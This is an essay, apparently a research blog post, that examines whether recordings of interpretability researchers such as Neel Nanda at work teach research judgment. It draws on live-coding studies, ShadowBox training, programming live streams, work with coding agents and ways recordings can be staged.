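All these tasks, such as throwing darts and writing functions that pass tests, had known answers. Viewers of research recordings mostly want to get better at deciding what to try when nobody knows the answer, and none of the experiments measured this. Rubin's project came closest, since students had more decisions to make, and it was also where live coding helped. This is limited evidence, because it was one positive result alongside others that showed no difference. Live coding gave no advantage on the 40-minute task in the later classroom experiment, though that task was much smaller than a project.

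Most of the learners were also beginners. In the online Python course, at least three quarters had never programmed before, and Shah and colleagues suggest that people at this stage may not be ready to pick up working habits. Baker had already run interpretability experiments when he watched Nanda, so he could compare Nanda's way of working with his own, which a first-week programming student can't do. This is good reason to think the experiments underestimate what an experienced viewer could learn, although live coding also didn't help the students on the data structures course in India, who were not beginners.

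Some of the tests came very soon after the teaching. Kardas and O'Brien's participants had one attempt within minutes of watching, so they had no time to make use of the demonstration through practice. This is much less of a problem for the programming courses, which lasted a whole term. But becoming a good researcher takes years, and none of these experimenters followed people for that long.

So the experiments are better evidence about viewers' testimony than about research recordings. Students can enjoy a demonstration, describe it accurately and believe that it helped them, and still do no better than students who never saw it. A viewer's statement that a recording was helpful should therefore count for very little. Baker's comment deserves more weight because he identified a specific fault in his own experiments, and one could in principle check whether his later experiments had the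 same fault.

A proper test would be simple to design. Experimenters could randomly assign people to spend three hours watching a research recording, reading an annotated notebook of the same session, or working on the problem themselves. Everyone would then investigate a new small model, and experienced researchers would rate the results without knowing which group each person was in. Giving each group the same amount of time would also answer Matuschak's question about efficiency.

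Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups takes about 175 people in each by the usual statistical standards, and that many would be hard to recruit from one small branch of alignment. Machine-learning students would be easier to recruit, but many would know too little interpretability to do the final task well. An experiment with a few dozen people could still detect a very large benefit, which is roughly what the most enthusiastic viewers claim.

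## Which research judgments a recording can teach

Nanda thinks people can learn most of what researchers call taste, but each part only as fast as they find out whether they chose well. A recording should therefore teach some parts much better than others, depending partly on whether the video shows how a choice turned out.

| When the result arrives | Typical choice | What the viewer sees of the result |
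|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Which plot to make next | The plot |
| Hours | Whether to drop an approach | How the replacement goes |
| Months | Which problem to work on | Usually nothing |

Nanda counts interpreting a single experiment among the skills people can practise in minutes or hours, but he thinks feedback on which experiment to run next takes weeks. A plot may appear in ten seconds, but the researcher may not realise until much later that a different plot would have saved a day. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he calls decisions about what to do next "tactical" and decisions about direction, including when to give up, "strategic".

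Coming up with good ideas takes the longest to learn because feedback on an idea can take months. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about coming up with ideas at first and to "cheat" by extending a published paper or getting a problem from a mentor.

### What a three-hour session contains

Suppose, as an illustration, that a researcher records for three hours and makes a plot every five minutes, which is close to the pace Nanda recommends. Viewers see about 36 small choices and perhaps three changes of approach. They also see the consequences of one choice of problem, which the researcher made before recording.

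At the same rates, the seven hours of research recordings on Nanda's channel in 2023 would contain 84 plots, seven changes of approach and two or three problems. Seeing 36 changes of approach would take 36 hours of video, and seeing 36 problems would take 108 hours. Even the 36 plots offer limited variety, because they all concern one problem and many follow almost automatically from the plot before.

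The problem in a recording may also be a poor one for viewers to imitate. Nanda chose his 2022 question partly because it would record well, which doesn't give viewers a reason to choose a similar one. By 2025, he listed work on small models trained on artificial tasks among the field's past fads, and gave his own work on modular addition as an example. He no longer recommends such projects, because researchers already know that these models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings would apply to real models.

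The previous-token model in the recording is this sort of project. It may have been a sensible choice in 2022, and the choice of problem hardly matters for a beginner's throwaway project, since Nanda says novelty isn't the point of those. But someone who watches the video today could pick up a taste in problems that Nanda has since abandoned.

### Why seeing a choice is not enough

To learn from a researcher's choice, a viewer needs to know what else the researcher could have done, why she didn't do it, and whether she was right. For example, a researcher might glance at an attention plot, say it looks messy, and start examining the MLP instead. She could have tried another attention head, trained the model for longer, or checked her code for a bug. A viewer who can't think of these alternatives won't notice that she made a choice.

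A researcher's reason for choosing the next step may be little more than a feeling. Nanda describes his sense of where to go next as excitement at unexpected structure and a tendency to flinch away from mess. A viewer would have to see him turn away from quite a few plots to work out what he counts as mess.

Viewers will find it harder to tell whether she was right to switch. If the MLP is informative, they know that switching worked, but not whether ten more minutes on attention would have worked better. If she gets nowhere, switching may still have been sensible given what she knew.

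A recording also shows only the situations an expert gets into. A beginner might lose an afternoon because they formatted a language model's input incorrectly, which can make its answers slightly worse without causing an error. An expert who formats the input correctly out of habit never shows viewers how to recover from this mistake.

Mentors can help with all of this. Nanda compares their advice to labelled training data, because the learner gets an expert's answer to a question about their own project and can ask for the reasoning. Learning from one's own projects is more like slow trial and error. A recording falls in between, since it contains many expert answers, but to questions the expert chose rather than the learner's own.

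### When to drop an approach

Nanda's advice about when to give up is easy to write down. On a short practice project, someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. On larger projects, he suggests changing approach after about five hours without learning anything new and seriously considering a different project after two days.

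A three-hour recording can include only one two-hour stretch without progress, so reading the rule is a much faster way to learn it. But the rule doesn't define what counts as learning something. A recording may help with that, because a viewer can see whether the researcher treats an ambiguous plot as progress or as another reason to leave.

People who don't ask themselves this question can waste a lot of time. In slides titled *Learning to Think Mathematically*, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld describes two students trying to find the largest triangle with its corners on a circle. They correctly guessed that it had three equal sides and began computing its area. Twenty minutes later they were still computing, and when Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help, they couldn't say.

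Calculating the area of one triangle doesn't show that every other triangle is smaller. Fixing two corners and moving the third would have been more useful. The area is largest when the third corner is as far as possible from the line through the other two, which makes the two sides that meet there equal. So the area of any triangle with unequal sides can be increased. The students had a good guess and could do the calculation, but they never asked whether it was worth doing.

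Schoenfeld charts such attempts on a timeline that shows when the person is reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying, with a row for each activity. He contrasts the students with a mathematician who used what he knew very effectively on a complex two-part problem.

Someone could chart a research recording in the same way, then record and chart an hour of their own work. The comparison doesn't rely on the narrator's reasons, and it could reveal that a beginner spent 50 minutes writing code without asking what they would learn from the result. Copying the expert's division of time would be a mistake, though. The triangle problem has a known answer, whereas Nanda says that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan is, so long stretches of exploring aren't necessarily a bad sign.

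### Pace, standards and confusion

Viewers can learn some things from an expert, most clearly pace, without being able to judge any single choice. They can count Nanda's plots without knowing which ones were good. A viewer who takes half an hour over each plot can see straight away that Nanda works faster, and can look for the cause in slow code, oversized experiments or too much time spent on labels.

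A recording can also convey standards, such as how much evidence a researcher wants before moving on and which code she tidies. Nanda treats knowing when to write quick, hacky code as a separate skill. Written advice on this tends to be vague, and an example shows roughly what one researcher considers good enough.

Nanda says that people new to interpretability often feel they should always have a plan, and that the long period without one trips them up. He tells them that being confused is fine, but a recording of an expert who is visibly lost for 20 minutes and carries on is probably more convincing.

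The pace in a recording may be misleading, since Nanda picks questions that suit quick experiments, and Matuschak felt pressure to get unstuck sooner when he was streaming. Viewers might also copy the pace without the judgment. Garrett Baker was making plenty of graphs before he watched Nanda, but he had no hypothesis to test with them. Confidence is easy to imitate too, and Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

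It is unclear how often viewers copy anything. In the live-coding experiments, students hardly even picked up the instructor's use of print statements, so the more common problem may be that viewers don't change how they work.

### Making the viewer choose

Five people watched Nanda's first research recording together and kept pausing it to predict what would come next. One of them told Nanda that this was a lot of fun, but didn't say how often their predictions were right or whether they got better at it.

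Pausing helps because viewers have to think of the alternatives themselves before seeing what the researcher does. Nanda recommends similar exercises with mentors and papers, and credits Chris Olah, an early leader of the field, as an inspiration. Before a meeting, the learner writes down what they expect the mentor to say, then asks about any answer that surprises them. With a paper, they stop after the introduction and guess the methods and main results.

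The guesses can be useful even when they're wrong, because it is hard to notice a surprise without having expected something else. Nanda told The Inside View that someone who can think of four explanations in five minutes is in a much stronger position than someone who can't think of any, even though the explanations are probably wrong.

Work from 1950 suggests that people can learn from think-aloud records if they have to find the lesson themselves. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how Bloom and Broder asked college students to think aloud while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. When weaker students didn't know an answer, they tended to skip the question or guess. Stronger students first ruled out the options that seemed wrong, which might leave them guessing between two instead of four. Bloom and Broder gave the weaker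 students the stronger students' records without telling them how to improve, and the weaker students' scores went up. However, ruling out wrong answers is simpler than choosing an experiment, and the weaker students were learning from other students, not from experts.

### ShadowBox

ShadowBox is a more structured way to make people choose. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Trainees read a realistic scenario that pauses at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts disagreed, trainees see the minority view as well.

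Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who worked through four incidents in a day. On the last one, the 14 officers who had been getting the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the other 15 scored 73.6. He didn't adjust for the officers' starting scores.

Klein, Hintze and Saab later adapted ShadowBox to work without an expert instructor. Klein and Borders tested this version on Marines and soldiers who were learning to deal with civilians abroad. They measured how often a trainee's top choice matched the panel's.

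| Group | Match on first scenario | Match on last scenario | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers | 46% | 59% | 20 | 8 |
| 31 Marines who did not | No clear difference from the other Marines | 44% | 14 | 17 |
| 30 Army lieutenants who saw them on a tablet | 48% | 58% | 20 | 10 |

The Marines took about three hours and the lieutenants 47 minutes on average. Klein and Borders describe the Marines' gain as 28%, because 59 is 28% more than 46. But each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the average Marine agreed with the panel on about half a decision more per scenario.

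There are other reasons for caution. All the Marines who saw the experts' answers were at one base, while about half of the others were at another. Klein and Borders found no clear difference between the bases, however. The lieutenants had no comparison group, so some of their gain may have come from practice. Klein and Borders both had ties to a company named after the method.

The choice of experts matters as much as the scores. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and dropped five whose answers didn't fit the approach they wanted to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. Those five had extensive combat experience overseas but little experience cooperating with civilians, so excluding them may have been right. Still, the trainees were learning to agree with three people the trainers had selected partly for their views, and even those three sometimes disagreed.

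On earlier deployments, the Marines had come to think of experts as people with no tolerance for risk and little interest in good relations with civilians, so Klein and Borders had to explain beforehand that this panel was the opposite. People apparently do absorb judgment from the seniors they work under, including judgment that doesn't suit their current job.

### A pause point worked through

An invented session shows how a similar exercise could work with a research recording. A researcher has trained a model like Nanda's to output the previous token, and it gets nearly every answer right. She suspects that it works by averaging, with roughly even attention in the first layer and a first MLP that turns the averages into something like a positional embedding. The viewer pauses the video and considers four next steps:

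- **A.** Remove the first MLP and see whether accuracy falls.
- **B.** Average the MLP's output at each position over many random sequences, and plot how similar the averages are.
- **C.** Plot the first layer's attention weights to see whether they are roughly even.
- **D.** Train the model again from a different random start.

The viewer would choose B, because it looks directly for a positional signal, and ranks the rest C, A, D. They predict that the researcher will choose C, since she has been plotting attention all session. They also write down a 70% chance that the weights will be roughly even.

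When the viewer presses play, the researcher chooses C and explains that it takes one line of code and could provide evidence against averaging within seconds. The weights are roughly even. In notes published with the video, she ranks the options C, B, A, D, with A third because the first MLP may matter for every input. In that case, accuracy would fall even if the MLP had nothing to do with position. Nanda says that novices often neglect dull explanations of this kind.

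| What the viewer wrote | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Own first choice: B | She chose C | 0 out of 1 |
| Prediction of her choice: C | She chose C | 1 out of 1 |
| Own ranking: B, C, A, D | Her ranking was C, B, A, D | 5 of 6 pairs in the same order |
| 70% chance of even weights | The weights were even | Error of 0.09 |

Four options make six pairs, and the viewer and the researcher agree on five of them, differing only on B and C. Two random rankings would agree on three pairs on average. The error in the last row is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If the weights had been uneven, it would have been 0.7², or 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 either way, so an average below 0.25 over many forecasts shows some knowledge.

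Klein and Borders also asked trainees what they would do and what they thought the panel would do, but scored only the first answer. The distinction matters for research recordings because a viewer who has watched all of Nanda's may predict his next plot very well without knowing why he makes it.

### What agreement does not prove

One match could easily be luck. With four options at each of 12 pause points, someone guessing at random would get three matches on average, and six or more about one time in 18. Real viewers would score higher just by ruling out implausible options.

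Even a long run of matches doesn't show that the viewer has the expert's reasons. One person might choose C because averaging predicts even weights, and another because they always look at attention first. Both get the same score here, but the second person would make the same choice in a model where attention had nothing to do with the question. This is why trainees in ShadowBox write down their reasons, though Klein and Borders left the reasons out of their analysis because they were hard to quantify.

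The listed options are also strong prompts, as Klein and Borders acknowledge, and in real research, thinking of the right experiment is often the hard part. Viewers can reduce this problem by writing down their own idea before they look at the list. Klein and Borders also describe a video version without lists, in which people click on anything that seems important and then compare the time, place and reason for each click with the experts'. This would suit interpretability, since a viewer could mark an odd square in a heatmap before the researcher mentions it.

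The expert may also be wrong. Klein and Borders measured agreement with the panel, and they say it is uncertain how that agreement translates into job performance. In research recordings, it would help if several researchers answered at the same pause points, so that viewers learned where experts disagree, though no known alignment recording does this. It would also help if viewers ran the option the researcher rejected, when she has published her code, much as MadHatter tested a different learning-rate schedule in Nanda's notebook. ShadowBox trainees never find out what their own choice would have led to, because the scenario follows a script.

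Forecasts such as the one about even weights avoid the problem because they can be checked against the model. A viewer whose forecasts improve over many sessions is probably learning something about transformers, even if the researcher has poor taste.

### Watching with someone else

The five viewers may also have benefited from watching together. In *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (2008), Chi, Roy and Hausmann had students solve physics problems while watching videos of other students solving the same problems with an expert tutor. Some watched alone and others in pairs. The pairs learned to solve the problems as well as the students who were tutored one-on-one.

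Among students who watched alone, those who took part actively did about as well as the pairs (roughly 54%), while passive watchers did about as well as students who had studied alone without a tutoring video (roughly 38%). The active watchers may have been better students to begin with. But the result fits the idea that a partner helps mainly by keeping people working on the problem. If so, a lone viewer with the notebook open could get much of the same benefit.

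*Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring* (Muldner, Lam and Chi, 2014) also found no significant difference between watching in pairs and being tutored, but with only 50 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The kind of video matters too. *Why students learn more from dialogue* examines an earlier experiment in which pairs learned more from videos of a tutor talking with a student than from videos of a tutor alone. Other studies had found the same advantage for people who watched by themselves. A research recording by one person is a monologue, and a read-along with a paper's authors is a dialogue between experts, with no student.

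The advising call from February 2023 is the closest thing to these tutoring videos in Nanda's blog index. In a call like that, someone can propose a next step, the mentor can suggest a different one, and they may well discuss why. Viewers would then hear an alternative, a reason and one expert's judgment, which a researcher working alone has little need to say aloud. The mentor's judgment is less reliable than a physics tutor's, since a mentor can be wrong about an experiment nobody has run. Even so, recorded mentoring may well teach viewers more per hour about choosing what to do next than recorded research does.

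## Live audiences, the cost of recording, and coding agents

An advising call helps partly because the person getting the advice can object or ask a question. Live stream viewers can do the same in the chat, but viewers of a recording can only comment afterwards. Nanda's first research recording got good comments, but they came too late to affect the session. If MadHatter had been watching live, Nanda might have found the learning-rate mistake in a minute or two. If Arthur Conmy had been there, Nanda would have heard at the start that Haviv and colleagues had already answered much of his question, and he might have picked another one.

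However, MadHatter had the notebook and plenty of time to read it, while a live viewer would have had to notice one wrong word as the code went by.

Interpretability has hardly any live streams. Bryce Meyer, the primary maintainer of TransformerLens, has held weekly live-coding sessions for members of an interpretability Slack group, and one member found them useful. But he uses them to fix bugs and add features and tests, which is closer to software maintenance than to research. Most of the evidence on live streaming comes from programmers who stream on Twitch and YouTube.

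### What live viewers contribute

*Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* (Chen, Lasecki and Dong, 2020) summarises an early study of these streams. In 2018, Travis Faas and colleagues observed nine streamers and interviewed five streamers and four viewers. They found that streamers and viewers mentored each other, both during the streams and outside them.

Alaboudi and LaToza (2019), in *An Exploratory Study of Live-Streamed Programming*, counted some of these exchanges in 20 hours of archived video from ten sessions by seven streamers. Viewers reported three defects and helped the streamers debug four more. In one case, a streamer was trying to explain an error when a viewer asked whether he had forgotten to copy a folder. He doubted it, but checked and found the viewer was right. Streamers and viewers also exchanged 38 tips, about one every half hour.

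At that rate, a researcher who streamed for three hours could expect help with about one bug. The true figure is probably lower, because Alaboudi and LaToza chose only sessions in which the streamer and viewers interacted. Most viewers don't write in the chat. In one session with more than 50 viewers, only 12 did. A viewer would also need to know some interpretability to be much help.

Some viewers' questions were about things the streamer had already explained, and others had nothing to do with the task. When one streamer worked through bug reports without a clear goal, viewers asked when the session would end. In interviews, streamers told Chen and colleagues that they could usually understand and answer questions, which tended to be about whatever the streamer had just discussed. But a question about a specific line of code stops making sense once the streamer has changed that line.

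### What the chat costs

When a viewer posted a link or suggested a library, the streamers in Alaboudi and LaToza's sessions almost always stopped to look at it. Two of the seven streamers said on stream that they usually do the same work faster offline. Streamers both answer the chat and narrate their work, and thinking aloud tends to slow people down even without an audience, so it isn't clear how much of the delay comes from the viewers.

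Streamers also often went quiet while working out the cause of an error, which left viewers with little to follow. One streamer recommended asking viewers the questions a programmer would normally consider silently. This may keep viewers interested, but it leaves even less time for quiet thought.

Bigger audiences can instead make it hard for viewers to take part, though an alignment researcher is unlikely to have this problem. Kokinda and Boyer (2025), in *The Other Side of the Screen*, surveyed 39 people who watch software and game development streams and interviewed nine. One said that writing in a large stream's chat felt like "shouting into the void". Another could no longer take part in a streamer's online community, which by their account had grown from about 5,000 members to a million.

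These viewers ranked contact with the streamer and other viewers as their main reason for watching, with enjoyment close behind. Nearly half watched people whose work was unlike their own, and one said that having someone else visibly working helped them stay on task. Over half said they had used something from a stream directly in their work, whereas only a few of the 12 viewers in Chen and colleagues' interviews had applied a technique to their daily work. Kokinda and Boyer recruited partly through the streamers' own communities, so their sample probably included many fans.

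### Watching afterwards

Live viewers can't control the pace. Some told Chen and colleagues that they fell behind when they stopped to look something up, and that interrupting the streamer to catch up felt wrong. Six of the 12 participants had returned to the archive of a stream they attended live. Archives also let later viewers hear the answers to other people's questions, and three participants said they looked for these.

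Seven of the 12 said they often had trouble finding what they wanted, since streams are long and unplanned and have no timetable. All 14 streamers wanted better archives. Some were willing to add timestamps but were tired after streaming for several hours and found it hard to follow through.

A researcher with a few knowledgeable colleagues may do best to stream to them and post the recording later. The colleagues can catch mistakes as they happen, and later viewers can pause and skip. The delay also gives the researcher time to remove anything private.

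### What the maker pays and gains

Half of the 14 streamers said that making a recorded video was slow or tedious compared with streaming, but they were thinking of scripted, edited videos. An unedited recording like Nanda's first read-along takes little more work than a stream, and the maker can still decide not to post it.

Streaming live may make mistakes less embarrassing. One streamer said that she sounds like a flight attendant in prepared videos, but doesn't care about making mistakes when she is live. Researchers may find it harder not to care, because their viewers could include future employers and reviewers. Publishing a notebook with a bug in it posed little risk to Nanda, but it would be riskier for a student looking for a first job.

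The streamers' own experience is more encouraging. A Google recruiter contacted one of the seven streamers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study because of his streams, and another streamer got several job opportunities. But people who lost an opportunity because of a stream, or found streaming too unpleasant, have probably stopped and wouldn't appear in such a study.

Four of the six streamers in Chen and colleagues' interviews who did not identify as men said that gender harassment was their biggest concern, while none of the eight men mentioned it. Much of the abuse came through the live chat, so posting a recording with comments turned off would avoid some of it, although one streamer got more of these messages by email and on Twitter.

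An audience can also help people get started, as a guest does for Nanda. One of Alaboudi and LaToza's streamers, a graduate student, said he enjoyed programming with an audience so much that he would work for five or six hours at a time. He often chose projects connected to his research. Working on camera may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise not start, even if it is a little slower.

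### What a researcher can't show

All 14 streamers worried about exposing personal information, such as passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service). They logged in to their accounts before starting, and eight shared only part of the screen. One streamer still estimated leaking a secret about once every six hours of screen time. If leaks happen at random at that rate, a three-hour session has about a 40% chance of at least one leak.

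Three of the streamers had used their employers' products on stream, and all three found it hard to keep company information confidential. One mentioned unannounced projects. Another worried most about users' privacy, so she never streamed from a development environment or her administrator account, and kept a separate streaming account without special access.

No alignment researcher is known to have made a comparable statement, but Nanda's interview with The Inside View illustrates the problem. He said he had found induction heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, and confirmed that the model wasn't open source. He could tell listeners the result in a sentence, but a recording of the work might have revealed much more about the model.

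A toy model trained during the session involves no such secrets, which is another reason to expect recordings to show small models and public code, even if the researcher spends most of the week on something else. Streaming unpublished results may also be a problem, since a competitor could watch and finish the project first. Programming streamers are a poor guide to that risk because many work on open source projects that anyone can already copy.

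### When an agent writes the code

In 2022, Garrett Baker wanted Nanda to explain the code that Copilot had filled in. A coding agent leaves much more to explain. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of how ten experienced developers communicate with GitHub Copilot while working on an unfamiliar application, describes agents that can inspect files, plan changes, edit several parts of a program, and run commands and tests. The developer decides what to ask, supplies relevant evidence and responds to the agent's work.

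Some of those decisions are now easier to see because programmers write them into instructions for language models. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, records short videos of himself solving real problems with these models. In a 2025 post on his blog, antirez, he recommends telling the model the goal, the style of code he wants and the invariants, which are conditions that must stay true. When he writes tests for vector sets, a Redis data type too new for the models to know, he also gives them the README file. A programmer working alone might never say any of this aloud, but someone watching Sanfilippo write the instructions can see what he thinks matters and what he expects the model to get wrong.

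How much viewers learn this way depends on how the programmer divides up the work. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports that people who handed the agent a whole task at once included expert knowledge in 47% of their requests for code changes, compared with 64% for people who went step by step. Working in smaller steps also gives viewers more chances to see the programmer check the result.

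The checks can be almost invisible. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examines videos of programmers who described their work as "vibe coding", which roughly means letting a language model write the code and paying little attention to it. The programmers would ask for a change, scan the new code, accept or reject it, and test the program. When scanning, they usually looked at how much code had changed and checked a few names and function calls rather than reading line by line. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds because he could tell immediately that it was what he wanted.

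A newcomer watching those two seconds would learn only that he clicked "accept". Knowing where to look seems to be another example of the routine expertise that Drosos and Guo found streamers leaving unexplained. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) describes vibe coders who hardly read the code and ask the AI about it instead. That could help viewers, because the answer appears on screen, but it may not happen often. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, only 11% of prompts asked the agent to explain its own changes.

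Good recordings of this kind of work are also scarce. Sarkar and Drosos began with 35 videos, but only six clearly met their four criteria: a realistic project, a large part of the process on screen, few cuts, and plenty of thinking aloud. One of the six disappeared from Twitch before they could analyse it. The remaining five total about eight and a half hours. All five used early-2025 tools, and none was about alignment research.

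### How an agent can hide a mistake

Nanda's loss spikes show what might go wrong. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to train the same two-layer model, and the agent writes the faulty schedule that MadHatter found, which multiplies the learning rate by max(1, step/100). Training becomes unstable at step 2,000, when the multiplier reaches 20. The researcher pastes in the plot and asks the agent to fix the spikes.

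The agent cuts the starting learning rate to a tenth of its old value. The learning rate now won't return to the level where the trouble began until the multiplier reaches 200, at step 20,000. If the run ends at step 10,000, the spikes disappear. The researcher accepts the change and goes on to the attention plots with the schedule still wrong.

Viewers of Nanda's recording saw him search for the cause. Viewers here would see only a request, some scrolling text and a smooth curve, and they might conclude that the original learning rate was simply too high. If the researcher asked for a plot of the learning rate at every step, the line would keep climbing after step 100, when it should have levelled off. The researcher and viewers could then see the mistake without reading the code.

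An agent's early choices can also influence later ones, which Sarkar and Drosos call "context momentum". In one video, a programmer who wanted historical exchange rates for a range of dates asked for historical rates and got a tool that looked up a single date. The result was good enough, so he carried on. When he later asked for a range elsewhere in the program, he got a single date again, and he blamed the earlier choice. In research, an agent might choose to average a plot over all inputs, and the researcher might not realise until much later that the average had hidden the interesting cases. A viewer who joined after that choice would be unlikely to notice the problem.

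Having an audience can discourage careful checking. One programmer in these videos said he could test part of the program but decided to "just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving. On a Twitch stream, after the streamer said she would review a change before putting it on her website, a viewer complained that code review wasn't vibe coding. Some programmers also reacted so enthusiastically to the AI's successes that Sarkar and Drosos thought viewers might overestimate the tools.

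### A format for recording work with an agent

These problems suggest a fairly simple format. The researcher explains the background, states the question, and says what result to expect. After that, most of the explanation should go to the moments when the researcher accepts or rejects the agent's work. An invented session on the previous-token problem might look like this:

| Time | In the recording | Published with it |
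|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | What the model has to do and what earlier papers found | Links to the papers |
| 0:06 | The question and a forecast | The forecast, in writing |
| 0:10 | First instruction to the agent | The full instruction |
| 0:13 | The agent works while the researcher answers questions | The agent's log |
| 0:21 | The loss spikes, and the researcher rejects a lower learning rate | The rejected code |
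| 0:24 | A plot of the learning rate shows the mistake | The corrected code and both plots |
| 0:32 | First attention plots | The notebook at that point |

The spoken introduction can be short if the background is also written down. In the sessions Alaboudi and LaToza watched, introductions averaged nine minutes, and people who joined later still asked what was going on. A few sentences in the video description would help latecomers and let everyone else skip ahead.

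A researcher can conveniently read the chat while waiting for an agent. A streamer who writes all the code by hand has to stop working to answer a question, but someone waiting three minutes for a training script doesn't. Most questions can wait for the next pause, though it may be worth interrupting the agent if a viewer has spotted a bug.

Before accepting the agent's result, the researcher should say what they are checking. A remark like "I'm looking at the schedule because the loss rose late in training" takes a few seconds and shows viewers where to look. Explaining every changed line would take far too long and turn the session into a lesson. Rejections deserve more time because the reasons for them often apply to other projects. For example, a smoother curve doesn't prove that a bug is gone.

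Saving a copy of the code after each accepted change would let viewers run it as it was at any point in the video. Three of Alaboudi and LaToza's seven streamers published their changes throughout their sessions, so viewers could test them immediately. Dated copies also give some evidence that the work happened in the order shown. The researcher should check the agent's log for secrets before publishing it, because the agent may have opened files that never appeared on screen.

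Software could add many of the timestamps. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) classified every second of recorded vibe-coding sessions into eight activities, including prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output and inspecting the result. A language model did the first pass. A similar program could mark every instruction and every wait. The researcher would then only need to add the few moments that changed the direction of the work, which might be manageable even when tired from streaming.

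## How viewers can tell unrehearsed work from staged work

The complaint that finished research hides how people did it is much older than research recordings. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the text of a BBC talk from the year before, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that it is, because papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not because they get the facts wrong. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, describe his target as a sanitized account of how scientists reach their conclusions.

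According to Medawar, biologists present the results in a paper without comment, then use a discussion section to consider whether they mean anything. He called this a "ludicrous pretence". He argued that researchers always have expectations before they start, and that these decide which experiments they run and which observations they treat as relevant, so he wanted the discussion to come first.

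Research recordings mostly avoid this fault. A narrator usually says why they want a plot before making it and interprets it as soon as it appears. Nanda sometimes makes plots without a hypothesis, so recordings could also help test Medawar's claim that researchers always expect something. Medawar would probably have replied that someone who plots the attention weights first expects to find something there.

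A recording can also mislead people more than a paper does. Researchers know that a paper is a tidy account written afterwards, in a form that editors often insist on. A recording looks like the work itself, so viewers are more likely to trust its timing and its mistakes. If the maker filmed five sessions and posted only the one that worked, the recording can give a false picture of research even though every minute of it is genuine. Ball's *Why science needs to talk about failure* connects Medawar's question with a research culture that rewards only success. Filming the work doesn't change that culture, because people still decide what to publish.

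### Five kinds of staging

Each kind of staging gives viewers a different wrong idea.

| Kind of staging | What the maker does | What viewers may misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Picks a question that should give a neat answer in the time available | How tractable research problems usually are |
| Rehearsal | Works through the problem beforehand | How quickly an expert sees what to do |
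| Editing | Cuts waiting, confusion or dead ends | How long the work takes |
| Performance | Works differently because people are watching | How the researcher works alone |
| Selective release | Posts only the sessions that went well | How often sessions succeed |

Nanda disclosed with his first research recording that he had picked a question that suited the format and would have withheld the session if it had been too messy. He seems to have tolerated a fair amount of mess, given how long he spent on the loss spikes.

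Viewers learned two things from Nanda's short disclaimer that they could not have learned from the video, however closely they watched. Rehearsal and editing can leave traces on screen, but a video contains no sign of the problems its maker rejected or the sessions they deleted.

Someone can also stage only part of a demonstration. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes a writing teacher whose students gave her essay topics, often ones they thought she would find difficult. One topic was that today's rock stars are more talented than the musicians of long ago. She began by saying that she couldn't name even one rock star, but as she thought aloud, she used phrases from cue cards, such as "I could develop this idea by". Her ignorance of rock music was apparently real, but the way she dealt with it was partly scripted.

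### What viewers see when failures stay private

Some invented numbers make the effect of selective release clearer. Suppose a researcher succeeds in 4 sessions out of 10, and releases 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Over 100 sessions, this would happen:

| Sessions | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Released | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Not released | 4 | 48 | 8% |

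Viewers see a researcher succeed in three out of four videos, and the failures in the rest may even make the channel look unusually candid.

The distortion depends on the ratio between the two release rates. In this example, the researcher is 4.5 times as likely to release a success as a failure, which turns 2-to-3 odds of success into 3-to-1 odds. Halving both rates, to 45% and 10%, would halve the number of videos, but 75% of them would still be successes.

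Viewers can't correct for this unless they know the release rates, but knowing how many sessions are missing lets them work out a range for the true success rate. If the researcher says that 52 of the 100 sessions are unreleased, the rate must lie between 36%, if all of those failed, and 88%, if they all succeeded.

Viewers can't learn much from Nanda's channel by this method. By 2023 he had published about 30% of his hours of research recordings. Even if every published hour went well, the share of all recorded hours that went well could be anywhere from about 30% to 100%. Viewers at least know about the unpublished hours, which may be no messier than the published ones, since he apparently meant to post them eventually.

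### What a long struggle proves

Many viewers probably treat a long struggle as a sign that nobody rehearsed the session. The more often staged videos include such struggles, the weaker that sign is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all recordings are unrehearsed, and that long debugging appears in 80% of those and 20% of staged ones. Out of 100 recordings of each kind, 80 unrehearsed ones and 20 staged ones contain long debugging, so a viewer who sees it can be 80% sure that the work is unrehearsed. If stagers notice what viewers look for and include long debugging in 60% of their videos, the viewer can be only 57% sure, because 80 of the 140 videos with long debugging are unrehearsed.

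A video without debugging also becomes harder to interpret, because its chance of being unrehearsed rises from 20% to 33% once people who stage videos start including debugging.

Planting a mistake takes little skill, and some teachers do it for good reasons. Learning Subwiki's *Live math video*, a page about unprepared mathematics on video, mentions lecturers who work through proofs without preparation, citing an online discussion of intentional mistakes as a teaching tool. A student might not be able to tell an unprepared lecturer's mistake from a planted one.

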